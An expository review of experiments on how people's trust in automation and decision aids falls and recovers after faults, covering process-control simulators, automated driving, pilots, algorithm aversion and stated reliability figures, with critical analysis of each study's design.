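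Under the beta-binomial rule described in the previous section, a failure counts for less as the record grows longer, but in Lee and Moray's equation a fault on trial 50 lowers trust by exactly as much as one on trial 5. With φ₁ at 0.6, only about 8 per cent of a change in trust is left after five trials. This fading helps when the system has changed, but otherwise it discards useful evidence. The equation also has no term for what an engineer tells the operator. If she learned overnight that someone had replaced the sensor, her trust could not rise until she saw the system perform on the next trial, whereas under Bayes' theorem she would revise it at once.

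The equation also predicts that trust will return to 8 after a short fault if output returns to normal, but in the experiment trust did not get back to 8. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model does not explain why past trust, performance and faults should add together. They also doubt that it applies beyond the experiment it came from, because its inputs, performance and faults, mean different things in different systems.

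### How manual control can block recovery

John Lee's later experiments focused on how much people used automation rather than how much they trusted it. In his second experiment, he recorded how much participants used each of three automatic controllers and modelled that use from their trust, their confidence in their own manual control, and each person's standing bias for or against automation. The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in use. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results.

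These figures are high, but not only because of trust. The individual biases account for lasting differences between people, and a time-series model of this type also predicts people's actions partly from their recent actions. People who have been running a pump by hand tend to keep doing so, whatever their reason for starting.

In a later model by Gao and Lee, an operator's preference for the automation is her trust in it minus her confidence in herself. Suppose she trusts the pump controller at 8 and herself at 7, so she uses the controller. A fault lowers her trust to 6, and she switches to manual. That night a technician fixes the controller. The next day she runs the pump by hand and every batch comes out well, but she learns only about her own skill. Her confidence in herself may rise to 7.5, which widens the gap. Even if the controller now works better than ever, she can't see that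 while running the pump by hand, so her trust stays at 6 and she stays in manual control.

A colleague who trusts himself at only 5 keeps the controller on after the same fault, so he sees it work properly the next day and his trust in it returns to 8. Lee and See suggest that such small differences could explain why operators' trust in the same automation varies so widely, with some settling into fully automatic control and others into fully manual. In Jieun Lee's experiment, three of the nine participants used only manual control of the pump and three used only the automatic controller, though they may have preferred those modes from the start.

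The loop is much weaker when people can watch the automation without relying on it. Lee and See give the example of a system that marks possible targets on a display. An observer who distrusts the marks can search the picture herself and still notice how often they are right. For a pump controller, showing the flow it would have chosen while the operator works by hand might help, because she could compare its choices with her own.

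Low trust has one helpful effect while the automation is on: people watch it more closely, as Muir and Moray found, and John Lee also found. Operators who trust a controller look at it less, so they can miss occasional faults and grow to trust it more. The operators with the most reason to learn that a controller has got worse are therefore badly placed to do so, as are those who need to learn that it has got better.

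Lee and See offer the loop as one possible reason why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiments. This is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the loop's effect. A simpler explanation is that nobody told the participants that the cause of the fault had been found or removed. A careful person who sees a pump fail for no known reason and then work again should expect more failures than she did before, so some of the lasting loss of trust may have been reasonable.

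### Drivers whose trust recovered

In a more recent simulator study, trust did recover fully. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested 40 drivers in a car that could steer and keep its speed on a motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 eight times per drive.

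In the third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, then did so again a few minutes later. This happened near the beginning of the drive for 20 drivers and near the end for the other 20. Trust fell immediately after the first swerve, by an average of 31 per cent in the early group and 35 per cent in the late group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the early group, whose recovery the researchers followed, trust was already rising again 10 seconds after the second swerve ended. It kept rising over the next two ratings and recovered fully. Kraus and colleagues had also found that trust in automated driving kept growing after a brief dip.

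Two earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether early or late failures damage trust more. Ebinger and colleagues attribute the disagreement to when trust was measured. A questionnaire at the end of a session exaggerates the effect of late failures, because they are still fresh in people's minds. Adding up ratings over the whole session exaggerates the effect of early failures, because they leave time for more low ratings. Comparing the ratings just before and just after a failure avoids both problems.

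Drivers in the early group also looked at the road more when the car swerved, and went back to the video about as quickly once the car drove normally again. By the end of the drive, they were watching the road no more than at the start.

Ebinger and colleagues treat these quick adjustments as high temporal specificity, and so as a sign of good calibration. This is right if the car's capability dropped for 20 seconds and then returned. But nobody had repaired anything, and a driver whose car has twice left its lane for no known reason should suspect that the cause is still there, even after ten uneventful minutes. Drivers' trust closely followed the car's behaviour, but that behaviour was a poor guide to the risk of a third swerve. On this view, full recovery looks more like overtrust, and the incomplete recovery in the pasteurization plant looks more reasonable.

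The two results may differ because the drivers had more reason to keep using the automation, and so kept seeing it work. After a short takeover, a driver who wants to finish her video has to switch the automation back on. The pasteurization operators could do their job in manual control for as long as they liked.

The first two drives, one in sunshine and one in heavy rain with poor visibility, tested the effect of risk. The experimenters told drivers that half their pay depended on how they drove in the rain. Average trust was 3.8 in the rain, compared with 5.7 in sunshine. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the video instead of 42 per cent. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. But the car also drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times in the rain and never in sunshine.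 The drifts were harmless, but a harmless pump error had reduced trust in Muir and Moray's plant, so some of the drop was probably a response to the car's worse driving. How much cannot be determined from this study.

### Trust ratings and pilots' use of automation

Trust and behaviour moved together in the driving study, but the US Army's aeromedical laboratory found no such link among pilots. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators manage four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring a system and handling communications. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, and the system prompted them to use it when their performance slipped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90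 per cent in the other two.

After each trial, the aviators filled in the twelve-item checklist that later researchers found less sensitive than other scales. Their answers did not predict how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts. Aviators who were more inclined to trust technology in general gave higher ratings but did not use the automation more. Whether the automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable also had no detectable effect on use.

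The aviators' use of automation varied widely by task. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. It seems they automated the tasks that needed constant attention, and accepted help when they were busy, regardless of what they thought of the automation.

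Ranes and colleagues reasonably conclude that questionnaires alone cannot predict how aviators will use automation, but they go too far in saying that the results indicate no relationship between trust and use. With 17 people, a simple correlation between two traits has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The aviators also rated the automation only as a whole, and a single score cannot explain why someone automated tracking but operated the radio herself. Muir and Moray, who reported a high correlation between trust and use, had asked about particular components.

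Even so, the strength of the link between trust and use of automation in the pasteurization plant is uncertain. In Jieun Lee's replication, trust in the pump and use of its automatic controller had a correlation of 0.31, which means they shared about a tenth of their variance. Like the low average correlation that Patton and Wickens found, this makes it risky to predict an operator's behavior from her trust rating.

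### Brief sessions and frequent faults

Experimenters need faults to happen during the experiment. If Lee and Moray's pump had failed on 1 trial in 1,000, about 95 per cent of participants would have completed 50 trials without seeing a fault. Lee and Moray therefore programmed two faults, and Ebinger and colleagues included two swerves in 15 minutes. An operator in a real plant may run good batches for years before the first serious fault. Simulator studies cannot show whether her trust would then fall less because of the long record or more because of the surprise.

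Researchers have partly answered this objection for one finding. In laboratory experiments, people busy with other tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation that they were supposed to monitor. Lee and See report the same result in later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, which addresses the concern that inexperienced participants or an unrealistic failure rate had caused it. This is good evidence about how people monitor automation, but those experiments did not study how trust recovers.

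The stakes in these experiments are also low. A crash of the simulated plant doesn't spoil any real milk, and Ebinger and colleagues told their drivers they could lose half their pay but then paid them all in full. People may be more willing to trust a car again after a fault when it cannot hurt them.

Simulated faults also usually begin and end with no maintainer involved. Jieun Lee told her participants that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants, but nobody reported what the problem was or that it was over. Ebinger and colleagues came a little closer to a maintenance message by telling drivers that each of the three drives used a different version of the automation, so that they would think of the drives separately. All 40 drivers heard this, so there is no comparison group to show whether being told a version was new led drivers to set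 aside their experience with the previous one.

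## Decision-aid experiments: how people adjust trust trial by trial

Operators of the simulated pasteurization plant saw two faults in three days. A decision aid, a program that recommends an answer but leaves the choice to the person, can fail a dozen times in ten minutes, and the experimenter can ask about trust after every failure. Experiments with such aids therefore give a much more detailed record of how trust changes.

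In the usual design, a participant first answers a question alone, then sees the aid's recommendation and gives a final answer. Some experimenters then show her the correct answer, so she can judge both her own accuracy and the aid's. Others don't, so she has to guess how accurate each was, as operators often do.

### How much each success and failure moves trust

Yang and colleagues ran one such experiment with 75 people. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials they saw two pictures, picked the one they thought they had seen before, read an algorithm's recommendation and picked again. The screen showed whether their final pick was correct, and they marked their trust in the algorithm on a line, which the researchers converted to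 a score from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it made mistakes but not how often.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
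| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues give effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, a difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Wrong recommendations changed trust more than right ones, with a *d* of 0.66 when both of the participant's answers were wrong and 0.62 when both were right. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more if the participant gave up a right answer to follow it than if she kept her answer (*d* = 0.36). After a right recommendation, the final outcome made no significant difference to trust.

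Trust also rose more after a right recommendation if the participant's first answer, given alone, had been wrong (0.53). It fell slightly more after a wrong recommendation if her first answer had been right, but this difference (0.24) was not statistically significant.

A careful person would also adjust her trust more after a failure than after a success, so this difference alone does not show a bias against the aid. Someone who expects an aid to be right 80 per cent of the time learns little from a success, because she expected it. Under the beta-binomial rule, a failure should lower her estimate four times as much as a success raises it (0.8 divided by 0.2). In the experiment, failures moved trust only 2.6 times as much as successes when the participant's own answers were wrong, and 3.1 times as much when those answers were right.

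Yang and colleagues call the other two effects biases. A wrong recommendation is equally wrong whether or not the participant follows it, so the final outcome should not affect her trust in the aid. But participants chose for themselves whether to follow the advice. One who gave up a right answer probably trusted the aid more at that moment than one who kept hers, so her trust had further to fall. The effect of a participant's own first answer can also be reasonable. If she assumes that pictures she finds easy should be easy for the aid too, its failure on an easy pair is stronger evidence that it is unreliable than its failure on a hard one.

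By the fortieth trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups whose aids were 70, 80 and 90 per cent reliable. Reliability had no significant effect on the size of the individual changes in trust. Trust in the less reliable aids ended lower because they failed more often.

### A model with separate weights for success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted the beta-binomial rule to describe how people's trust moves. In their model a person keeps two running totals, α for the evidence in a machine's favour and β for the evidence against it:

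after a success, α increases by w_s

after a failure, β increases by w_f

expected trust = α / (α + β)

The weights w_s and w_f and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person. For someone new, the model can start from values typical of earlier participants. According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission and found a typical error of 0.072.

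If both weights are 1, the model is the ordinary beta-binomial rule, which is the correct way to learn about a machine that never changes. Suppose a person starts with α at 9 and β at 1, so her trust is 0.90. One failure lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82, and nine successes in a row return it to 0.90. If her weight for failures is 3 instead, the same failure lowers her trust to 9/13, or 0.69, and she needs 27 successes to return to 0.90.

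Unequal weights also cause an error that more experience does not correct. If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the correct rule's estimate of its reliability settles at 0.90. The estimate of a person who counts each failure three times settles at 0.75, however long she uses the machine. If she counted successes and failures three times each, she would overreact early on but still end up at 0.90.

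When trust is above one half, a failure moves it more than a success does even if w_s and w_f are equal, because it has further to fall than to rise. A large drop after a failure therefore does not show that a person's weights are unequal. To find out whether they are, researchers have to fit the model to a whole run of ratings.

Unlike Lee and Moray's equation, the model never forgets, so failures from before a repair count as much as ever.

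One set of weights does not fit everyone. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people steer a drifting circle to the centre of a screen while an automated detector told them whether drone photographs showed a threat. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. They fell into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, "disbelievers" had very low trust, and "oscillators" had trust that swung widely. A curve averaged across all three groups may therefore describe very few people. Guo and Yang had found the same groups with more reliable machines.

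Chung and Yang's detectors also show that a single reliability figure is a poor guide to how a person should respond. The detector that was 62 per cent reliable raised 44 alarms, of which 8 were real, and gave 56 all-clears, of which 54 were right. The one that was 70 per cent reliable raised 60 alarms, of which 40 were real, and gave 40 all-clears, of which only 30 were right. A person could sensibly ignore most of the first detector's alarms but rely on its all-clears, and do nearly the reverse with the second, a difference that one trust rating per trial cannot record.

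### Why people miss an improvement

In these experiments, the aid's reliability stayed constant, but Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, changed it as people worked. Participants identified the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an aid. In the first experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another.

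Trust started high in the group with the declining aid and fell as the aid got worse. But trust also fell in the group whose aid was improving. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, reports that trust kept falling in this group even after the aid had become perfect. Trust rose in a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent. Rittenberg and colleagues advise that people start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable.

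The participants received no feedback on performance, so they could judge the aid only against their own answers, which were an unreliable standard. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. She will agree with a useless aid on 50 per cent of trials and with a perfect one on 80 per cent. If she assumes her own answers are correct, even the perfect aid will seem wrong one time in five. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, she will agree with the useless aid on 50 per cent of trials and with the perfect one on 60 per cent, a difference she could easily miss. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the aid's reliability affected trust more when people's confidence in themselves rose, which fits this reasoning.

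A poor standard for judging the aid can explain why trust rose too little, but not why it fell. A possible explanation from the laboratory is that people given a bad aid soon learned that its advice was not worth considering and stopped checking it, so they could not discover that it had improved. If so, a similar trap keeps a pump operator in manual control, although these participants had the recommendations in front of them the whole time.

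Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes research on people who learn whether a machine's recommendation was correct only if they act on it. A doctor who ignores a program's advice to test a patient, for example, may never find out whether the patient was ill. People in this position can underrate a good machine even if they have no prejudice against machines, because they see only some of its successes.

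The groups that started at 50 and 70 per cent took part in different experiments, and their aids improved by different amounts (50 and 30 points), which weakens the comparison between them. The results still show that improvement alone may not restore trust when nobody tells people that the aid has changed or shows them the right answers. They do not establish a threshold of reliability below which trust cannot recover.

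### Do people abandon algorithms after seeing them err?

The best-known claim about machine errors is that people forgive them less readily than human ones. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made this claim based on five studies with more than 2,300 people in total. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how highly real students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. All but the control group saw the students' true ranks.

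Each participant then chose whether to use only the model's predictions or only her own for the next ten students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. The same happened in a study where they chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, and in two studies on airline passenger numbers where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who had seen both sets of predictions had seen the model do better.

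In the first study, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked what percentage of predictions would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The average bonuses reveal what the right answers were:

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own predictions | 48% | 27% |
| The model's predictions | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
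| Actual figure | 18% | 14% |

People who watched the model began with far too high an opinion of it. Watching it lowered that opinion and made their trust better calibrated, though they still overrated it. Those who had watched only the model went wrong because they corrected their view of it but not their view of themselves. Those who had seen both the model's performance and their own made a mistake in reliance, because most of them bet on themselves even though they still thought the model was more accurate.

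These figures partly support the claim that people forgive human errors more readily. Making predictions lowered people's estimates for themselves by 10 points, while watching the model lowered their estimates for it by 18. Dietvorst and colleagues add that some participants kept using the model after seeing it err and others rejected it without having seen it perform, so errors cannot be the whole explanation.

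By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. The two results are compatible if people start out favouring algorithms and lose that preference when they see them make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' control group did begin with more confidence in the model than in themselves.

Measuring how trust changes after an error requires an experiment with repeated decisions. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 people manage a river's flood defences over ten rounds. In each round, participants predicted the water level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their prediction and then learned the true level. Half thought the adviser was an algorithm and half thought it was a human expert, but both groups received the same forecasts. The first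 forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30 per cent of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

Leffrang and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice. For example, someone who predicted 300 centimetres, was advised 400 and settled on 340 gave the advice a weight of 0.4. The bad forecast did not reduce this weight more for the algorithm than for the expert. From the second forecast to the tenth, the algorithm's weight then rose by about 0.3 more than the expert's, a large difference given the average weight of 0.36.

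This is weak evidence of a faster recovery. The comparison uses only 76 people and two of the ten forecasts, and it meets the usual standard of statistical significance only after adjusting for people's initial expectations. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods, which may have persuaded people that the bad forecast was a fluke. Still, the study gives no sign of the immediate drop that algorithm aversion predicts.

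Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analysed a much larger dataset of 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions, in which people with diabetes could use an algorithm or their own judgement. They used the algorithm less after it made a mistake and more after they made one themselves, and the increase was larger than the decrease. This is the opposite of the asymmetry Dietvorst and colleagues proposed. The field data alone cannot settle the question, because patients who use such an algorithm may think better of it than most people do, and they chose when to follow it.

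Lin therefore ran a laboratory experiment, which produced both patterns. People favoured humans when they made a single choice and algorithms when they chose repeatedly. One possible reason is that a wrong decision matters less when people can reverse it on the next round, and they learn something about the algorithm each time they use it. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study had to commit to ten predictions at once and received no feedback while making them. Whatever the reason, that study's result is a poor basis for predicting that an operator who uses a machine every day will abandon it after an error.

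### Advisers that are always wrong

Newer experiments use advisers that can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability and similar subjects. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. Depending on the group, all, half or none of the assigned answers to the first four questions were right. On the fifth, the model always argued against the student's answer.

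In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95 per cent of students if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the model's record made no difference, with figures of 90, 88 and 89 per cent.

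The 61 per cent is striking. By the beta-binomial rule with a uniform prior, a student who has seen an adviser fail four times out of four should give it only a 1 in 6 chance of being right next time. But the researchers had picked a fifth question that the student felt unsure about. In a third experiment with 420 students, they instead used the question she had answered correctly with the most confidence, and assigned feedback at random:

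| Share of students whom the model talked out of a right answer | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant. In the top row, students who had learned from feedback resisted the bad adviser much better, but were easily misled by a good one that suddenly went wrong. They had little reason to expect the change, since the adviser had just corrected two answers they had felt sure of and nothing warned them that it had changed.

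The result without feedback partly follows from the design. Each student had been confidently right about two of the first four questions and confidently wrong about the other two. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong would therefore each agree with her twice and disagree twice, so a student who judged them by her own firm beliefs would have given both the same score. Jones and colleagues balanced the questions deliberately, but people outside a laboratory are probably right about most of the things they feel sure of, so an adviser's agreement with them would be some evidence of its accuracy.

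The students did notice some errors. In the first two experiments combined, the model persuaded 84 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. These figures come from the first conversation, before the model had a track record. Students who got no feedback also thought the model that was always wrong made more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), but they followed both equally often on the fifth question.

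Students in the third experiment were more likely to follow an adviser with a bad record if they could talk to it. Some students talked to the model, while others saw only a one-line message naming an answer. Among those who had feedback and an adviser that was always wrong, 21 per cent of those who talked to the model followed its advice, compared with 6 per cent of those who saw only the message. These results apply most directly to assistants that explain themselves fluently whether or not they are right, and less directly to equipment such as a pump controller, which doesn't explain its output.

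### People who do not update and people who update too little

Even after feedback, people often report the same level of trust as before. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

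The original analysis had found that, overall, people adjusted these beliefs about half as much as Bayes' theorem required (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would mean a full adjustment). In 67.3 per cent of the reports, people did not adjust their beliefs at all. In the rest, they adjusted them almost fully, with a slope of 0.949.

The second figure makes people look better at adjusting their trust than they are, because it excludes every occasion when someone should have changed their answer and didn't. Rounding can also produce it. Suppose a person's belief rises by 2 points after each of five successes, but she reports only in tens, answering 70 four times and then 80. Four of her reports show no change and the fifth shows five times too much, although she has learned exactly what she should have. Biswas and colleagues warn that a person's belief may have changed even when her report hasn't,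 and they treat the 0.949 as a description of the data rather than a measure of how well people learn.

Rounding probably does not explain everything. If people were only rounding, jumps like the one from 70 to 80 should roughly make up for the reports that stay still, and the overall slope would be close to 1. People whose reports never moved also had as much to learn as the others. They began about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and were still 30 points away at the end of a task, while everyone else had narrowed the gap to 21. Reports moved more often when the result was further from what the person expected.

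It is harder to distinguish individuals who never update their trust from those who update it weakly. A model with no updating fitted best in 233 of 656 ten-trial sequences. But when Biswas and colleagues simulated people who never updated, their method identified only 60 per cent of them correctly, so ten trials are too few to classify one person.

An operator who adjusts trust too little will recognise that a machine has been repaired after seeing more good batches. More batches will not be enough for an operator who has stopped adjusting, who may need a summary of the machine's recent record or a direct prompt to reconsider it. An average slope does not distinguish between these two kinds of operator.

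### What tasks with low stakes leave out

Most of these participants had little to lose. Yang and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of one to five dollars, and those in the laboratory completed the 40 trials in about nine minutes. Lee and See define trust as requiring vulnerability, so some of these ratings may be closer to guesses about accuracy.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, also distinguish trust from mere confidence. They tried to supply the missing risk by asking 364 people online to imagine working as military operators or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person watched a classifier label 14 images with at most one false alarm, then rated their trust in it. Trust depended on the classifier's accuracy and on the timing and seriousness of the error. But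 nobody was in danger, and participants received the same hourly pay whatever they answered. The study can show how people think they would react to a serious error, but they might react differently if an error hurt somebody.

Participants face no real risk, which could bias the results in either direction. As in the simulators, they may react little to an error that cannot hurt them. They may also save effort by following advice they would otherwise check, or by leaving the trust slider where it is, which could explain some of the unchanging ratings in Biswas and colleagues' study. Rating trust every few seconds may also make people pay closer attention to the aid than they would on an ordinary shift.

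Insulin dosing has stakes that these tasks lack, and it produced a different result from the single choices in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. Repetition is probably a more important difference than the stakes, because Lin obtained the same pattern as in insulin dosing by having people choose repeatedly in a laboratory.

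## Experiments on telling operators how reliable a system is and why it fails

In most of the decision-aid experiments, participants had to judge the aid by watching it work. Engineers can also tell an operator how reliable a system is, why it makes mistakes, how likely its current answer is to be correct, or what it cannot handle. Such information often raises trust, which improves calibration only if the operator trusted the system too little before, and worsens it if she already trusted the system too much.

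### A stated reliability figure

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested how long a wrong reliability figure continues to influence people. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. Participants did two tasks at once with automation that was 75 per cent reliable. The experimenters told each participant that it was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable.

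Participants at first expected roughly the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90 per cent no longer differed significantly from the true figure. Those told 60 per cent underestimated the automation's reliability throughout both experiments.

The beta-binomial rule does not predict this difference. Suppose people give the stated figure the weight of 40 imaginary trials, then see 100 real ones, of which 75 go well. Someone who was told 90 per cent should then estimate 79, and someone who was told 60 should estimate 71, so both are about 4 points off. But if each observed failure counts one and a half times as much as a success, the estimates become 73 and 65. The first is nearly right and the second is 10 points too low, which resembles the experimental result. If this explanation is correct, the first estimate should eventually fall too low as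 well, but the four-day experiment showed no sign of that.

The wrong figures had little effect on how much people used the automation. An engineer who understates a system's reliability as a precaution may therefore give operators a lasting low opinion of it without making them noticeably more careful.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people respond when a model's stated accuracy differs from the accuracy they observe. They recruited 1,994 people online to predict whether people who had been on a speed date would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some learned that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate on earlier data, and others heard nothing about its accuracy. After 20 predictions, everyone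 saw that the model had got 80 per cent of them right, and then made 20 more.

When the stated accuracy was higher, people switched to the model's answer more often and reported more trust in it. The effect shrank after the feedback screen but did not disappear. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

It was reasonable for people to keep some trust in the stated accuracy, because the researchers had tested the models on 500 earlier cases and there were only 20 new ones. By the beta-binomial rule, someone who knew this and thought the new cases were like the old ones should have lowered their estimate only from 95 to about 94 per cent, or raised it from 60 to about 61. However, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 cases right, so people also had reason to suspect that the new cases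 were harder.

In a second experiment, the model got either 55 or 100 per cent of the first 20 predictions right. The stated accuracy had almost no further effect after participants saw the model score 55 per cent, but it still had a significant effect after they saw it score 100 per cent. A model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would get 20 out of 20 right less than once in 25,000 attempts, so a perfect score should have discredited a low stated accuracy too. The lasting effect of the stated accuracy fits Barg-Walkow and Rogers' finding that people are slow to give up a low figure, though the tasks were very different.

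The stated accuracy could not have improved calibration overall in the first experiment, because it led people to trust the model to different degrees when they had all seen the same predictions. Yin and colleagues also found signs that people raised their trust when the model had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Exaggerating a good system's accuracy may therefore keep people from trusting it as much as they otherwise would.

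Many systems come with a description of their reliability instead of a number. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 30 people approach a foggy junction 16 times each in a simulated automated car. The car advised them either to brake for a pedestrian or to drive on, and they had seven seconds to choose. Its advice was right 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Before each drive, a message described either the car's chance of success, such as "relatively high", or its chance of failure, such as "relatively low".

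The wording had no significant effect on trust, which averaged 3.47 out of 5 for the success wording and 3.56 for the failure wording. Several participants had not noticed any difference, and one wanted to know what the adverbs meant in practice. Trust rose with the car's reliability, from 3.09 to 3.40 to 4.05. But the groups with more reliable cars also read more favourable descriptions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the description from that of the car's performance.

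Participants followed the advice 52, 76 and 100 per cent of the time, which almost exactly matches the three levels of reliability. This match is weak evidence of calibrated trust, because participants could see the junction for themselves and chose correctly in 98 per cent of drives. Anyone who ignored the advice and looked at the road would have produced nearly the same figures.

A wrong reliability figure or a vague description matters more because experience can be slow to correct trust. Rittenberg and colleagues' participants did not notice that an aid had improved, and a lack of feedback seemed a likely reason. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants got immediate feedback on their performance while the automation's reliability changed, but trust still fell in both groups and did not follow the changes. A reliability figure could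 help in such cases if someone keeps it accurate after every repair.

### Reasons why a system may fail

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which people searched slides of Fort Sill, a US Army post, for a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also judged whether the soldier was in each slide. Participants initially thought the aid was reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

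The explanation corrected excessive distrust among people using a reliable aid, but made overtrust more likely among people using a poor one. People can know why an error happens without knowing how often it happens. They may also consider an error less serious if they understand its cause, although it can spoil just as many batches as one they don't understand.

Explaining why an aid fails can be very useful if the explanation tells people when to expect an error. Suppose an aid is right on 80 slides out of 100, and most of its errors come from tree shadows shaped like people. It gets 71 of the 75 slides without such shadows right, but only 9 of the 25 slides with them. An operator who knows this should trust the aid at about 95 per cent on slides without the shadows and 36 per cent on slides with them. Her overall trust should stay at 80 per cent. If learning about the shadows makes her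 trust the aid more on every slide, she has misunderstood the explanation.

Showing people how a model works can improve their general understanding of it while making them worse at judging a particular answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow the model more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

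### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

Pilots particularly need to know when an aid is wrong about ice, because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses. Acting on a wrong diagnosis may be worse than having none. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches involving icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status and nine had a display of commands to follow. Accurate information improved their handling of the ice, but with inaccurate information they did worse than pilots with no aid. Inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came from the command display.

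McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, point out that an overall reliability figure makes it hard to decide when to follow an aid. Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and a pilot on her own is right 75 per cent of the time. With only these figures, she should always follow the aid. But if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time in one half of cases and 65 per cent in the other, and a display shows which half she is in, she can follow the aid in the first half and use her own judgement in the second, and she will be right 85 per cent of the time.

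McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that showed pilots how confident an automated aid was. The aid used a neural network to detect icing. One group of pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls, in which the wings lose lift, more often reversed their first response when it was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is stronger evidence of improved calibration than a higher trust rating would be, because both their estimates and their decisions improved.

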